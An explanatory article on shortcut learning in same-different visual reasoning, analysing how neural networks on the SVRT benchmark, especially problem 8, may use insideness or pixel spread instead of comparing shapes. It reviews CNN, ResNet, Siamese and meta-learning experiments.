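# Shortcut learning in same-different visual reasoning: when a network uses insideness instead of comparing shapes

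## The same-different task, insideness and shortcuts

A same-different task asks whether two shapes in an image are identical, ignoring changes the task allows, such as changes in position or size. Psychologists have long used such tasks to study abstract thought in people and animals. Computer scientists use them to test artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples. A network can score well without comparing the shapes if some easier property of the images correlates with the right answer. One such property is insideness, also called enclosure, which means that a point or shape lies within a closed contour.

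In a constructed example, a white image holds two closed black curves, a small one inside a large one, and the question is whether they have the same shape apart from size. A person would compare the two outlines bump by bump. Now suppose a network was trained on images in which every "same" pair was nested and every "different" pair lay side by side. The rule "answer 'same' if one curve lies inside the other" gives the right answer on all of these images. Moving the small curve out of the large one changes the rule's answer to "different", although neither shape has changed. Putting a small curve with a different shape inside the large one still produces the answer "same".

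### Sameness and position

Sameness is a relation between two curves, unlike jaggedness or roundness, which a single curve can have. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, distinguish perceptual concepts such as "cup", which can apply to one thing, from relational concepts, which need at least two. Sameness also does not depend on any particular shape, since two triangles can be the same and so can two blobs. The machine-learning researcher Matthew Ricci, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?*, described sameness as a simple question about an image that "has nothing to do with its features".

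What it takes to compute the relation is easiest to see in a very small network. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, define the task on two lists of numbers, with the label 1 if the lists are equal and 0 if they are not, and build a solution by hand from four internal units. Write A for the total of the first list and B for the total of the second. Up to a constant factor, the network's output is then

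|A + B| − ρ|A − B|

where ρ is a positive weight and a positive output means "same". For two equal lists the second term vanishes and the output is positive. For two lists drawn independently at random, the output is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is about 94% for ρ = 10 and approaches certainty as ρ grows. The working part is the subtraction, which sets one input against the other. Even this network takes in only one number from each list, so two different lists with nearly equal totals defeat it. It also receives its two inputs already separated, whereas a network that looks at an image must first find the two shapes.

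Insideness is also a relation between two things, but it depends on their positions. It still holds if the inner curve is replaced by any other that fits, but ends if the inner curve moves a short distance across the outer contour. That move doesn't affect sameness, whereas the replacement usually ends it. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) tested the two relations separately, using pairs of shapes for sameness and a dot inside or outside a closed figure for enclosure. A closed curve cannot contain a full-size copy of itself, even a rotated one, so insideness can stand in for "same" only where the task lets the two shapes differ in size.

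### The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test

Much of the research on sameness in neural networks uses the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), which Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*. It consists of 23 problems. For each problem, a program generates black-and-white images of irregular closed curves and sorts them into two classes according to a rule. The solver sees the images and their classes but not the rule. Memorizing individual shapes doesn't help, because the program draws the curves at random.

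Twenty members of the Johns Hopkins University community, aged 18 to 21, attempted all 23 problems. They saw one image at a time, chose a class and learned at once whether they were right. Earlier images stayed on the screen in their correct groups. An attempt succeeded if the person gave seven right answers in a row within 35 images. Of the 460 attempts, 397 succeeded, and in those people saw an average of 6.27 images before learning the rule, usually fewer than 20. People found it easy to learn both sameness and insideness. Nineteen of the 20 learned problem 1, which depends only on whether two shapes are the same, after 3.3 images on average. All 20 learned problem 4, which depends only on whether a small shape lies inside or outside a big one, after 2.6 images on average. The best learning program that Fleuret and colleagues tried, which predates the current kind of network, got its error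 rate below 10% on only 11 of the 23 problems after 10,000 training images.

The rules in the appendix to their paper fall into three groups:

| What separates the classes | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sameness | 1, 5, 7, 15, 19, 20, 21, 22 | Problem 19: whether two shapes are the same apart from size and position |
| Position | 2, 3, 4, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 18, 23 | Problem 9: whether the largest of three shapes stands between the other two |
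| Both | 6, 8, 13, 16, 17 | Problem 17: whether three identical shapes are equally far from a fourth, different one |

Other studies sort the problems differently. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) sorted them by the wording of their rules, separating rules that use "same" or "identical" from those that use phrases such as "touching" or "next to". In *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021) grouped the problems by how well networks of several depths learned them from training sets of several sizes. This produced the same broad division, except that problems 6 and 17, which an earlier study had counted as spatial, were grouped with the sameness problems. Problem 8, which combines sameness with insideness, has also been classified both ways. Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez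 and Piater (2016) listed it under comparison in *25 years of CNNs*, while a 2020 survey by Stabinger, Peer and others lists it under position, for reasons the next section explains.

### Networks, training and tests

A neural network turns the pixels of an image into an answer through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. Training changes the weights in many small steps to bring the network's answers on labelled images closer to the labels. The labels give the class of each image but not the rule used to assign it.

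A convolutional neural network (CNN) computes features by applying small learned filters at every position in the image. The first layers typically respond to edges, and later layers combine those responses into larger and more complex patterns. Many CNNs pool the responses of neighbouring positions, which makes the exact position of a feature matter less. Residual networks, or ResNets, are CNNs in which some connections skip layers, which makes very deep networks easier to train. ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, appears often in this literature.

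A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In every layer, self-attention determines how much each patch contributes to the updated version of every other patch, so two distant parts of an image can exchange information from the first layer on. In a CNN, information from two distant shapes is combined only in later layers, where each unit covers a wide area of the image. Self-attention may therefore make shapes easier to compare, and there is some evidence that it does. When Vaishnav and colleagues added it to a ResNet-50, the network learned the harder SVRT problems from fewer examples. However, neither design forces a network to compare shapes.

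Training accuracy is the share of training images that a network classifies correctly. A network can score highly by memorising those images, so researchers also measure its accuracy on images held out from training. In the standard test, both sets come from the same source and are made by the same procedure, so any regularity in the training images also appears in the test images. An out-of-distribution test uses images that differ systematically from the training images, so those regularities may be absent. For same-different tasks, this test normally keeps the same-different relation but changes how the shapes look.

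Quanta Magazine describes 2021 experiments in which the psychologists Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers trained CNNs to near-perfect scores on SVRT shapes and then altered small details. Drawing the outlines two pixels thick instead of one often cut accuracy to barely above chance. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) report better results in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*. They used ten types of shape and tested a six-layer CNN on a type left out of its training. They trained it with meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new version of a task from a few labelled images, here four to ten. Accuracy on the unseen type was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten types. The same architecture, trained in the ordinary way on the same images, stayed close to the 50% expected from random guessing, even on types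 it had trained on.

A test with new shapes may not reveal that a network relies on insideness. If the new shapes are still nested when they match and apart when they differ, a network that uses only insideness will classify every pair correctly. To detect the shortcut, the test has to change how the shapes are arranged as well as how they look.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions. They reach this definition by narrowing down the rules a network might adopt. Only some rules fit the training images, and only some of those also work on new images from the same source. This last group contains the intended rule, which still works when the images change in ways that should not matter, and the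 shortcuts, which do not.

Their illustration is a small network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network does well on new images with the same layout but guesses at random once the positions vary, because it learned the objects' locations rather than their shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. Scores on images with the original layout could not have shown whether the network was using shape, location or pixel count.

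Unlike an overfitted rule, which works on the training images but fails on new ones from the same source, a shortcut works on both, so the standard test doesn't expose it.

A network that really compares two outlines can still make ordinary mistakes, such as missing a small dent in one of them. These errors should occur mostly when the shapes are nearly alike, whereas an insideness rule tends to fail when nesting and sameness disagree, even if the shapes are plainly different. In practice, it can be hard to tell from errors alone whether a network is comparing shapes. SVRT produces its "different" pairs by drawing two random curves, which seldom resemble each other, so Stabinger and colleagues warn that matching a few rough local features may be enough to solve the task. They show pairs that a ResNet-50 with over 90% accuracy on problem 1 wrongly classified as the same, including two different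 shapes that each had three sharp corners. Either a coarse but genuine comparison or a check for matching corners could produce that error.

Both CNNs and vision transformers can learn shortcuts. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) trained one of each to name shapes in images where texture usually predicted the shape. The CNN scored 89% on test images where texture and shape agreed and 5.6% on images where they conflicted. The transformer's score fell from 100% to 3.8%. Both networks were small and the task was artificial, and the size of the drop depends on how reliably texture predicted shape in training.

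### Different computations with the same answers

Interpretability research tries to find out what a network computes to reach its answer. If two computations give the same answers on every test image, we cannot tell from the test score which one the network uses, and an account of the network based on that score is a guess. The usual guess is that the network works the way people do, which Geirhos and colleagues call the "same strategy assumption". In the same-different task, people compare shapes, so we presume that a network that solves the task does too.

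Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, asked people and networks to tell images with a closed outline from images with an open one. People were right 88% of the time and a ResNet-50 99.95%. People are thought to trace the line all the way round, but high accuracy does not show that a network does the same. A network that could see only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, too small for any tracing, still came close to 90%. A map of how much each patch contributed to its answers highlighted the loose ends of short line segments, which occurred only in the open images. The ResNet-50 seems to have used something else, since it coped with altered images on which the patch network failed, but it too fell almost to chance on several sets with changed line width or colour.

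The same ambiguity exists within a single architecture. Tong and Pehlevan show that one simple network can learn sameness in two ways, depending on how much training changes its internal representations. When they change a lot, the network develops units that stand for "same" and "different" and needs few training examples. When they hardly change, the network can still solve the task, but incidental details of the input affect its accuracy. The number of distinct training items it needs also grows, at worst, with the square of the input's size.

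The problem also arises in newer vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave such models two sample images that shared a pattern, for instance small-large-small, and asked which of two further images belonged with them. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused the old objects without the pattern. When answering directly, GPT-5.4 chose the image with the pattern every time, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32% of the time. Prompting GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step raised its rate to 83%. In the open models whose internals the researchers examined, the direct answer depended on particular components that carry the relation. When those models wrote out their reasoning first, they reached the relational answer without relying on these components.

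## How insideness can predict the right answer

An image of two shapes belongs to one of four types, because the shapes can be the same or different and the smaller one can lie inside or outside the larger one. Insideness and sameness give the same answer on congruent images and opposite answers on conflict images.

| | Nested | Not nested |
|---|---|---|
| **Same shape** | Congruent: "nested means same" is right | Conflict: "nested means same" is wrong |
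| **Different shapes** | Conflict: "nested means same" is wrong | Congruent: "nested means same" is right |

The score of the rule "nested means same" depends only on how common each type is. Suppose half the images belong to class 1, where the shapes match, and half to class 2, where they differ. Let p be the share of class-1 images that are nested and q the share of class-2 images that are. The rule gets a class-1 image right with probability p and a class-2 image right with probability 1 − q, so its accuracy is

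(p + 1 − q)/2

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, the rule is right on 95% of images. The other 5% are conflict images, so a network that has learned the rule can gain at most five percentage points by also learning to compare shapes. With p = q, the rule scores 50%, no better than guessing. This holds even if 95% of the images in both classes are nested, because only the difference between p and q matters. If nesting is more common among the different pairs, the opposite rule ("nested means different") does better than chance. The best score from insideness alone is therefore (1 + |p − q|)/2.

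### How the correlation gets into the images

A difference between p and q can arise unintentionally. In a constructed example, a program makes images for the task of judging whether two curves have the same shape, ignoring size. It draws a large curve and a small one, tosses a fair coin to place the small one inside or beside the large one, and starts again if the outlines cross. A shrunken copy of a curve often fits inside the original because its outline bends the same way as the contour around it, while a small curve of a different shape is more likely to cross that contour.

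Suppose that matching curves always fit, that different curves cross in 60% of the attempts to nest them, and that curves placed side by side never cross. In class 1, half of the finished images have one curve inside the other, so p = 0.5. In class 2, 100 attempts leave 50 images with the curves side by side and 20 with one inside the other, so q = 20/70, or about 0.29. Insideness alone then predicts the class with about 61% accuracy. If different curves cross in 90% of the attempts to nest them, accuracy rises to about 70%.

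The programmer can prevent this by fixing the number of images of each type in advance. Ricci and colleagues used a related design in PSVRT, a version of SVRT with small random patterns of black and white squares instead of curves. They labelled the same images in two ways, by whether two patterns matched and by whether they were arranged horizontally or vertically. The images include all four combinations of sameness and arrangement.

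Fleuret and colleagues, who designed SVRT, tried to remove gross differences between the two classes of each problem, for instance by equalising the average number of black pixels. But they report that many "tells" remained, and their main example is problem 8.

### Problem 8 and the spread of black pixels

Each image in problem 8 contains a large shape and a small one. In class 1, the small shape lies inside the large one and is a scaled copy of it. In class 2, according to the appendix by Fleuret and colleagues, the small shape is either outside the large one, or inside it but not identical to it. Stabinger and colleagues add in their 2016 description that the shapes are identical when the small one is outside the large one.

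The correct rule for problem 8 thus requires both insideness and sameness. Looking at insideness is part of solving the problem, and it becomes a shortcut only if the network ignores the shapes. The formula still applies, with "nested means class 1" as the rule. All class-1 images are nested, so p = 1. If s is the share of class-2 images that are nested, then q = s and the accuracy of insideness alone is

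1 − s/2

The rule fails only on nested pairs with different shapes. A network that looked only at sameness would get every class-1 image right but, if the 2016 description is complete, only a share s of class 2, for an accuracy of (1 + s)/2. The accuracies of the two rules always add up to 150%. At s = 0.5, each rule scores 75%, so a network needs both relations to do well. At s = 0.1, insideness alone scores 95% and sameness alone scores 55%.

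Fleuret and colleagues found that an even cruder measurement works. They were trying to explain how boosting, a method that combines many simple threshold tests on measured properties of an image, could do well on some problems. In problem 8, they point out, the large shape encloses the small one in class 1 "but not in the second category", so the black pixels are more spread out in class 2. A single threshold on the variance of the pixels' positions misclassifies only 9% of images.

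A short calculation explains why variance works. Let a be the fraction of black pixels that belong to the large outline, V and v the variances of the large and small outlines about their own centres, and d the distance between the centres. The variance of all the black pixels together is

aV + (1 − a)v + a(1 − a)d²

Only the last term depends on how the shapes are arranged. In a constructed example, the outlines are circles with radii of 30 and 15 pixels. The large outline has twice as many black pixels as the small one, so a = 2/3. The variance of a thin circular outline about its centre is its radius squared, so the first two terms add up to 675. If the small circle is inside the large one, the centres are at most 15 pixels apart and the last term is at most 50. If it is outside, they are at least 45 pixels apart and the last term is at least 450. The total is at most 725 for nested circles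 and at least 1,125 for separate ones, so any threshold between these values classifies them without error. In SVRT the sizes and outlines vary, so the two ranges overlap.

This test doesn't trace a contour or check whether anything is inside it, so a network could benefit from the nesting in problem 8 without detecting insideness itself.

### Two CNNs on problem 8

Five years later, Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater trained CNNs on SVRT and got high scores on problem 8, but had reason to distrust them. They compared LeNet, a small CNN from 1989, with GoogLeNet, a much larger one from 2014. They trained a separate copy of each network on each problem, using 20,000 images per class, and tested it on 10,000 new images per class. The images were 64 by 64 pixels for LeNet and 224 by 224 for GoogLeNet. The researchers left out problems 3, 11 and 13 because they could not generate images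 of the right size for them.

On eight problems that depend on comparing shapes, including problem 1, LeNet's accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.59, and GoogLeNet's was 0.50 or 0.51. On the eight problems that need no comparison, LeNet averaged 0.95 and GoogLeNet was almost perfect. The remaining four problems (6, 8, 16 and 17) didn't fit the pattern. The table shows their results and those for three simpler problems.

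| Problem | What the solver must judge | LeNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sameness | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 19 | Sameness apart from size | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Insideness | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 8 | Sameness apart from size, and insideness | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 6 | Which shapes match, and their distances | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 17 | Which shapes match, and their distances | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 16 | Whether shapes are mirrored or merely shifted | 0.98 | 0.50 |

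Problem 8 combines the judgement required in problem 19, which both networks failed to learn, with the one required in problem 4, which both learned. Their scores on problem 8 are close to those on problem 4. Stabinger and colleagues suspected that the program that generates the images was leaving an unwanted pattern in problems 6, 8 and 17 that could let a network tell the class without comparing shapes.

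To test this, Stabinger and colleagues made new versions of the three problems in which all the shapes within each image were identical, so comparing them could not help. They reasoned that a network that had relied on comparison would fail on the new versions, while one that used some other pattern would do about as well as before. They trained and tested the networks on the new images, and accuracy hardly changed. LeNet's score went from 0.94 to 0.95 on problem 8 and from 0.76 to 0.75 on problem 6. The researchers concluded that the networks were exploiting an unintended pattern and that shape comparison contributed nothing. They did not say what the pattern was or mention insideness as the explanation.

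Stabinger and colleagues used a different check for problem 16. Each image has three shapes on the left and three on the right, and the class depends on whether those on the right are mirror images or plain copies. LeNet reached an accuracy of 0.98, while GoogLeNet stayed at chance. Since LeNet had received much smaller images, they suspected that drawing the shapes at 64 by 64 pixels introduced a pattern that revealed the class. When they retrained LeNet on images of 128 by 128 pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5.

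That drop fits their explanation but does not prove it. In a larger image, each of LeNet's small filters covers less of a shape, so the network may have failed to learn a harder version of the problem. The control on problem 8 is better evidence because it changes the shapes but not the image size.

### What the identical-shapes control leaves in place

Stabinger and colleagues argue that, in theory, the versions with identical shapes should be unsolvable, but this is wrong for problem 8, because the position of the small shape still carries information. The class-1 images and the class-2 images in which identical shapes lie apart stay the same, since their shapes already match. Only the nested class-2 images, whose shapes differ, have to change, and there are two ways to change them.

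One way is to replace the small shape with a copy of the large one. The result looks like a class-1 image but has the class-2 label, so no method can reliably classify it. Insideness alone then achieves the best possible accuracy, 1 − s/2. The other way is to leave such images out. Then all class-1 images are nested, no class-2 images are, and insideness is always right. Stabinger and colleagues do not specify which they did. In either case, nesting remains informative as long as some class-2 images are not nested.

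The same objection applies to problems 6 and 17. Each image in problem 6 has two pairs of identical shapes, and in class 1 the distance within one pair equals the distance within the other. If all four shapes look alike, a solver can't see which ones belong together, but it can check all three ways of pairing them. In class 1 at least one pairing always gives equal distances, while in class 2 that happens only by coincidence. In problem 17, class 1 places one odd shape at the same distance from three identical ones. If all four shapes look alike, a solver can still check whether any one of them is equally far from the other three.

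A high score on the modified images therefore shows that positions, or something correlated with them, are enough to predict the class, not that the image generator has a defect. In problems 6 and 17, LeNet may have measured distances or found a cruder statistic similar to the variance threshold.

The control also required retraining LeNet, so it shows what a network can learn from images in which the shapes always match, but not directly what the original network did with the original images. The original LeNet could have compared shapes, and the retrained one could have switched to position. But both versions probably used position on problem 8, because LeNet was at chance on problem 19, where it had 40,000 images from which to learn the same comparison.

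A test specifically for insideness would reverse what Stabinger and colleagues did. The small shape would be inside the large one in every image, and the two shapes would match in class 1 and differ in class 2. If a new network trained on these images reached only 50% accuracy, that would indicate that the original network's success came from position. Testing the original network on conflict images, which a later section covers, avoids training a new one.

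### How many class-2 images are nested

Insideness alone can account for LeNet's accuracy of 0.94 only if s, the fraction of class-2 images that are nested, is about 0.12 or less. If half of the class-2 images were nested, insideness alone would score only 0.75, and LeNet would have had to use something else as well.

The published descriptions don't establish the value of s. In their main text, Fleuret and colleagues write as if no class-2 image were nested, which would make s zero. Their appendix includes nested images with different shapes in class 2 but doesn't give their proportion, and neither does the 2016 paper by Stabinger and colleagues. The program that draws the images determines s, so someone could estimate it by generating a large sample of class-2 images and counting the nested ones.

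However, the published scores do limit s. A method that cannot tell whether nested shapes match can score at most 1 − s/2 on problem 8, so if such a method reaches an accuracy A, s is at most 2(1 − A). The next table applies this to several methods. The support vector machine in the table, another standard learning method that Fleuret and colleagues tried, used only counts of black pixels in rectangular areas. The figures for the small CNNs of Ricci and colleagues and the ResNet-50 of Funke and colleagues come from the later survey by Stabinger and colleagues, who read them off published graphs.

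| Method | Problem 4 (insideness) | Problem 19 (sameness) | Problem 8 (both) | Largest possible s without comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance threshold | – | – | 91% | 0.18 |
| Support vector machine | 93% | 51% | 91% | 0.17 |
| LeNet | 98% | 51% | 94% | 0.12 |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 50% | 91% | 0.18 |
| Small CNNs | 100% | 60% | 95% | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50, 100 training images | 100% | 54% | 92% | 0.16 |
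| ResNet-50, 1,000 training images | 100% | 76% | 99% | 0.02 |

All of these scores on problem 8 are far above the 75% that insideness alone would give at s = 0.5. Either s is small or the methods could compare nested shapes. Their poor results on problem 19 make the second possibility less likely but don't exclude it, because nested shapes may be easier to compare than separate ones. The gap between the outlines is fairly regular when the inner shape is a copy of the outer one and uneven when it isn't, and a network might detect that difference.

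The variance threshold gives stronger evidence here because we know exactly what it measures. It responds to how far the black pixels are spread, not to the gap, so it cannot separate the nested pairs in class 2 from those in class 1 unless they also happen to differ in size or placement. Its 9% error rate therefore makes a value of s much above 0.18 unlikely. The identical-shapes control may give a tighter limit. If Stabinger and colleagues kept the nested images in class 2, LeNet's accuracy of 0.95 means that s was at most about 0.10, however well LeNet could compare shapes.

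We can also roughly estimate s by comparing problem 8 with problem 4, where insideness is the whole rule. Fleuret and colleagues tried two learning methods with three sets of image measurements each. With 10,000 training images, the error rate was two to three percentage points higher on problem 8 than on problem 4 in all six combinations. If the extra errors all came from nested class-2 images, s would be around 0.05. This assumes the images of the two problems are otherwise alike, which may not be true. Ricci and colleagues warn that SVRT problems differ in visual structure as well as in their rules, so a difference in scores may not come from the rules.

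The evidence thus favours a small s, which suggests that insideness, or a simple correlate such as pixel spread, accounts for most of the 2016 networks' performance on problem 8. The networks may not have applied an exact insideness rule, however. If s is 0.12 or less, such a rule would have scored at least 94%, but GoogLeNet reached only 91% despite its perfect score on problem 4. Stabinger and colleagues trained each network only once per problem, so chance differences between training runs could also explain the shortfall.

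Later networks did better. With 28,000 training images, Funke and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 100% on problem 8. Insideness alone could not produce that score if class 2 contained more than a few nested images. The network also scored 99% on problem 19, so it had some way of telling whether shapes of different sizes matched, though not necessarily by comparing them carefully. *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non--Local Tasks* (2021) attributes such successes mainly to weaknesses of SVRT, such as the rarity of different shapes that look alike.

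The results also help explain why Stabinger and colleagues moved problem 8 from the comparison category to the position category in their later survey. They give no reason for the move and name only problems 6, 16 and 17 as exceptions to the usual pattern, but the new label matches how networks behave. Vaishnav and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 needs only 500 examples to do well on problems 4 and 8, and their analysis grouped problem 8 with the spatial problems. However, the new label hides the anomaly, because a score of 94% looks unremarkable for a position problem, even though the rule for problem 8 also requires the shapes to match.

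The same doubt applies to the human results. All 20 people in the experiment by Fleuret and colleagues learned problem 8, after about five images on average. Seven right answers in a row were enough to succeed. If s is 0.1, someone who looks only at insideness is right 95% of the time and has about a 70% chance of getting any given seven images right. Some participants may therefore have succeeded without noticing that the shapes had to match.

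## Why a network learns position cues before shape comparison

The CNNs of 2016 scored over 90% on problem 8 but stayed at chance on problem 19, which can only be solved by comparing shapes. One likely reason is that roughly judging position takes much less computation than comparing shapes. Another is that training pushes a network only weakly towards comparison once an easier cue has removed most of its errors.

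### What each judgement requires

The pixel variance that separates most images in problem 8 depends on four totals: the number of black pixels, the sums of their horizontal and vertical coordinates, and the sum of their squared distances from a fixed point. A program can add these up in any order without knowing which curve a pixel belongs to. A CNN can estimate similar totals because its last layers take weighted sums of features from all over the image. Pooling does little harm because the estimates need only rough locations.

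Totals like these do not reliably show whether two curves have the same shape. A hypothetical network that counts the sharp corners in an image would get eight for two curves with four corners each, but also for a curve with three corners and a curve with five, because the total does not record which curve each corner came from.

To compare the curves, a network has to work out which pixels belong to which curve, then describe each curve in a way that does not depend on its position or, in problem 19, its size. It must keep the two descriptions apart until both are complete, then match them part by part. Convolution helps with the description because it applies the same filters at every position, but nothing in a standard CNN keeps the two curves separate. The four-unit network that Tong and Pehlevan built by hand performs only the matching step, because its two inputs are already separated.

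A weighted sum of pixels also gives a better clue to nesting than to sameness. Suppose the large curve always lies near the centre of the image, and weight every pixel by its squared distance from the centre. The weighted sum of the black pixels tends to be larger when the small curve lies outside the large one, so a single layer of weights gives a useful clue to nesting. No weighted sum gives a comparable clue to sameness if the program draws random curves and arranges them alike in the "same" and "different" classes. The classes then differ only in how the two shapes relate. Each curve taken alone has the same distribution in both classes, so the sum has the same average in both.

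### The 2018 experiments

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) tested how far this difficulty extends. Their article is the full account of work that Ricci and colleagues summarised in a conference paper. They trained nine small CNNs, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on each of the 23 SVRT problems. Each network trained on a million images per problem, and the researchers reported the best of the nine scores for each problem.

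The networks did worse on sameness problems than on position problems. Even the best network scored not much above 50% on problem 7, where six shapes form either three matching pairs or two matching triplets, and on problem 20, where one shape may be the mirror image of the other. People learned problem 20 after about six images. The deeper networks did significantly better than the shallow ones on sameness problems, while the best and worst of the nine networks differed by less than ten percentage points on position problems.

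Kim and colleagues then used PSVRT, whose position and same-different tasks share the same images, to check that the gap came from the rules and not from how the images look. It also let them vary three properties of the images:

| Property | Range | Effect on learning sameness |
|---|---|---|
| Width of each square pattern | 3 to 7 pixels | No visible effect |
| Width of the area in which the patterns could lie | 30 to 180 pixels | Lower accuracy, and more than half of the runs failed above 60 pixels |
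| Number of patterns | 2 to 6 | Lower accuracy |

For each setting, a four-layer CNN was trained ten times from different random starting weights, on 20 million newly generated images per run. Each run's score was its accuracy averaged over all of training, so a network that learned at once would score close to 1 and one that never learned would score 0.5. With the position label, every run began to improve immediately and soon approached 100% accuracy. With the same-different label, accuracy stayed at chance for a while and then jumped, or stayed at chance until the end. Among the runs that learned, the average score fell from about 0.95 to 0.8 as the area or the number of patterns grew.

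Kim and colleagues concluded that the CNNs had learned by "rote memorization". They suggested that the networks stored the possible arrangements of the two patterns rather than the images themselves, since the images were always new. Their working hypothesis was that a CNN learns "subtraction templates", filters with one positive and one negative region. If identical patterns lie in the two regions, their contributions cancel. Each template works for any pair of patterns in one particular arrangement, so a network needs a different template for every distance and direction between the patterns.

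This idea fits the results because the networks failed more often as the number of possible relative positions grew, while increasing the number of possible patterns had no visible effect. Two patterns 4 pixels wide can have about 1,400 relative positions in an area 30 pixels wide, 6,300 in one 60 pixels wide and 62,000 in one 180 pixels wide. The number of possible patterns rises far more, from 512 for patterns 3 pixels wide to more than 500 trillion for patterns 7 pixels wide.

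However, Kim and colleagues inferred the templates from learning curves and did not look for them inside the networks. The hypothesis also implies that the number of patterns should hardly matter, but accuracy fell as the number rose. A shortage of storage cannot fully explain the difficulty either. When the researchers made the network wider or deeper, the successful runs became more accurate, but more runs failed to learn anything. A larger network should have had more room for templates, so part of the difficulty seems to lie in finding a solution during training.

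### Receiving each shape separately

To test whether the difficulty came from separating the patterns, Kim and colleagues built a Siamese network, in which two copies of the same CNN feed their outputs into a shared classifier. They split each PSVRT image into two images, each with one pattern in its original place, and gave one image to each copy. This network learned sameness within 5 million images at every area size, and about as easily as it learned position. In informal trials, even versions with a single convolutional layer learned sameness much faster than the ordinary CNN.

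The matching step was easy once the two patterns arrived separately. But the researchers separated the patterns themselves, so the experiment does not show how a network might learn to separate them.

Kim and colleagues also tested a relation network, which takes features from every pair of locations in a CNN's last layer and looks for relations between them. These features can cover part of a pattern, both patterns or only background. The relation network got worse as the area grew and failed in all ten runs at 180 pixels. In a separate test with coloured shapes, they trained it to judge sameness on 11 of 12 combinations of colour and shape. It reached about 90% accuracy on those but stayed at chance on the missing combination, although it had seen that colour and that shape in other combinations.

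Kim and colleagues argued from these results that feedforward networks, which pass information through their layers only once, have a "fundamental inability to efficiently and robustly learn visual relations". They suggested that people succeed because of feedback processes such as attention and working memory, which let them pick out objects and compare them one after another.

### What later networks changed

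Funke and colleagues challenged that conclusion with a deeper feedforward network, a ResNet-50 already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They trained it further on each SVRT problem, using only 28,000 images per problem compared with a million for the 2018 networks. It scored above 90% on all 23 problems.

Funke and colleagues then repeated the training with 1,000 and 100 images, going through the smaller sets more often so that the total amount of training stayed the same. Accuracy fell faster on sameness problems than on position problems. With 100 images, the network was close to chance on problem 19 but still perfect on problem 4. When they started from random weights instead of the ImageNet ones, accuracy dropped only slightly on all but one of the position problems, and more on the sameness problems.

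They also objected to the argument about feedback. The success of a network with separated inputs does not show that feedback is necessary, because other mechanisms might also work. Any network with feedback that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a feedforward network with more layers. People come to SVRT with a lifetime of visual experience, so their fast learning is weak evidence of how hard sameness would be to learn for a visual system that started from nothing.

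Vaishnav and colleagues measured the difference in difficulty more closely by training ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers from random weights on every problem, using 500 to 120,000 images. The table lists the problems for which they report a sufficient depth and training set size.

| Training images | Layers | Problems learned well | What the rules involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18 | 2, 3, 4, 11 | Closeness, contact or insideness |
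| 500 | 50 | 8, 10, 18 | Nesting and sameness (8), or a symmetrical layout (10, 18) |
| 500 | 152 | 9, 12, 15, 23 | Size and position (9, 12, 23), or sameness of four shapes (15) |
| 120,000 | 50 | 21 | Sameness apart from size, position and rotation |

Nine of the eleven problems that needed only 500 images depend on position alone. The other two, problems 8 and 15, may both offer a position cue that networks can use instead of comparing shapes. In problem 15, the task is to judge whether four shapes are identical. Vaishnav and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the networks used the layout, which looks like a square when the shapes match and a trapezoid when they differ.

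Networks may learn sameness problems slowly because they lack good features for irregular curves or because the rule itself is hard to find. To separate these explanations, Vaishnav and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on SVRT images with shuffled labels, so that it could learn what the curves look like but not the rules. They then froze its convolutional layers and trained only the final layers on each problem. Even with this pretraining, the network did not fully learn the hardest group of sameness problems from 15,000 images. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was the rule. The test is not conclusive, because the frozen features may have lost details needed for comparison. But a ResNet-50 with all its layers trainable did not fully learn those problems from 15,000 images either.

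These studies refute the claim that convolutional networks are fundamentally unable to learn sameness, at least for SVRT. Vaishnav and colleagues found that ResNets could learn all 23 problems with enough layers and enough images. The need for feedback is also unproven. The studies still support a weaker version of the 2018 claim, that sameness takes more examples to learn than position and depends more on the network's depth and starting weights. Neither group used PSVRT, so they did not test whether a ResNet-50 would also fail when the area is large enough. Changing the architecture does not automatically remove the problem either. A vision transformer with about as many weights as a ResNet-50 did poorly on most of the hard problems, even after training on 100,000 images.

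Small CNNs can also learn to compare shapes, as Gupta and colleagues showed by applying meta-learning to the network designs of Kim and colleagues. After meta-learning on all ten types of shape, the six-layer network was almost perfect on new images of every type, while the two-layer network remained at chance on most. Ordinary training of the same designs mostly failed, although a two-layer network reached 99% on one type and 80% on another. The failures of 2018 therefore depended on the training method as well as the architecture.

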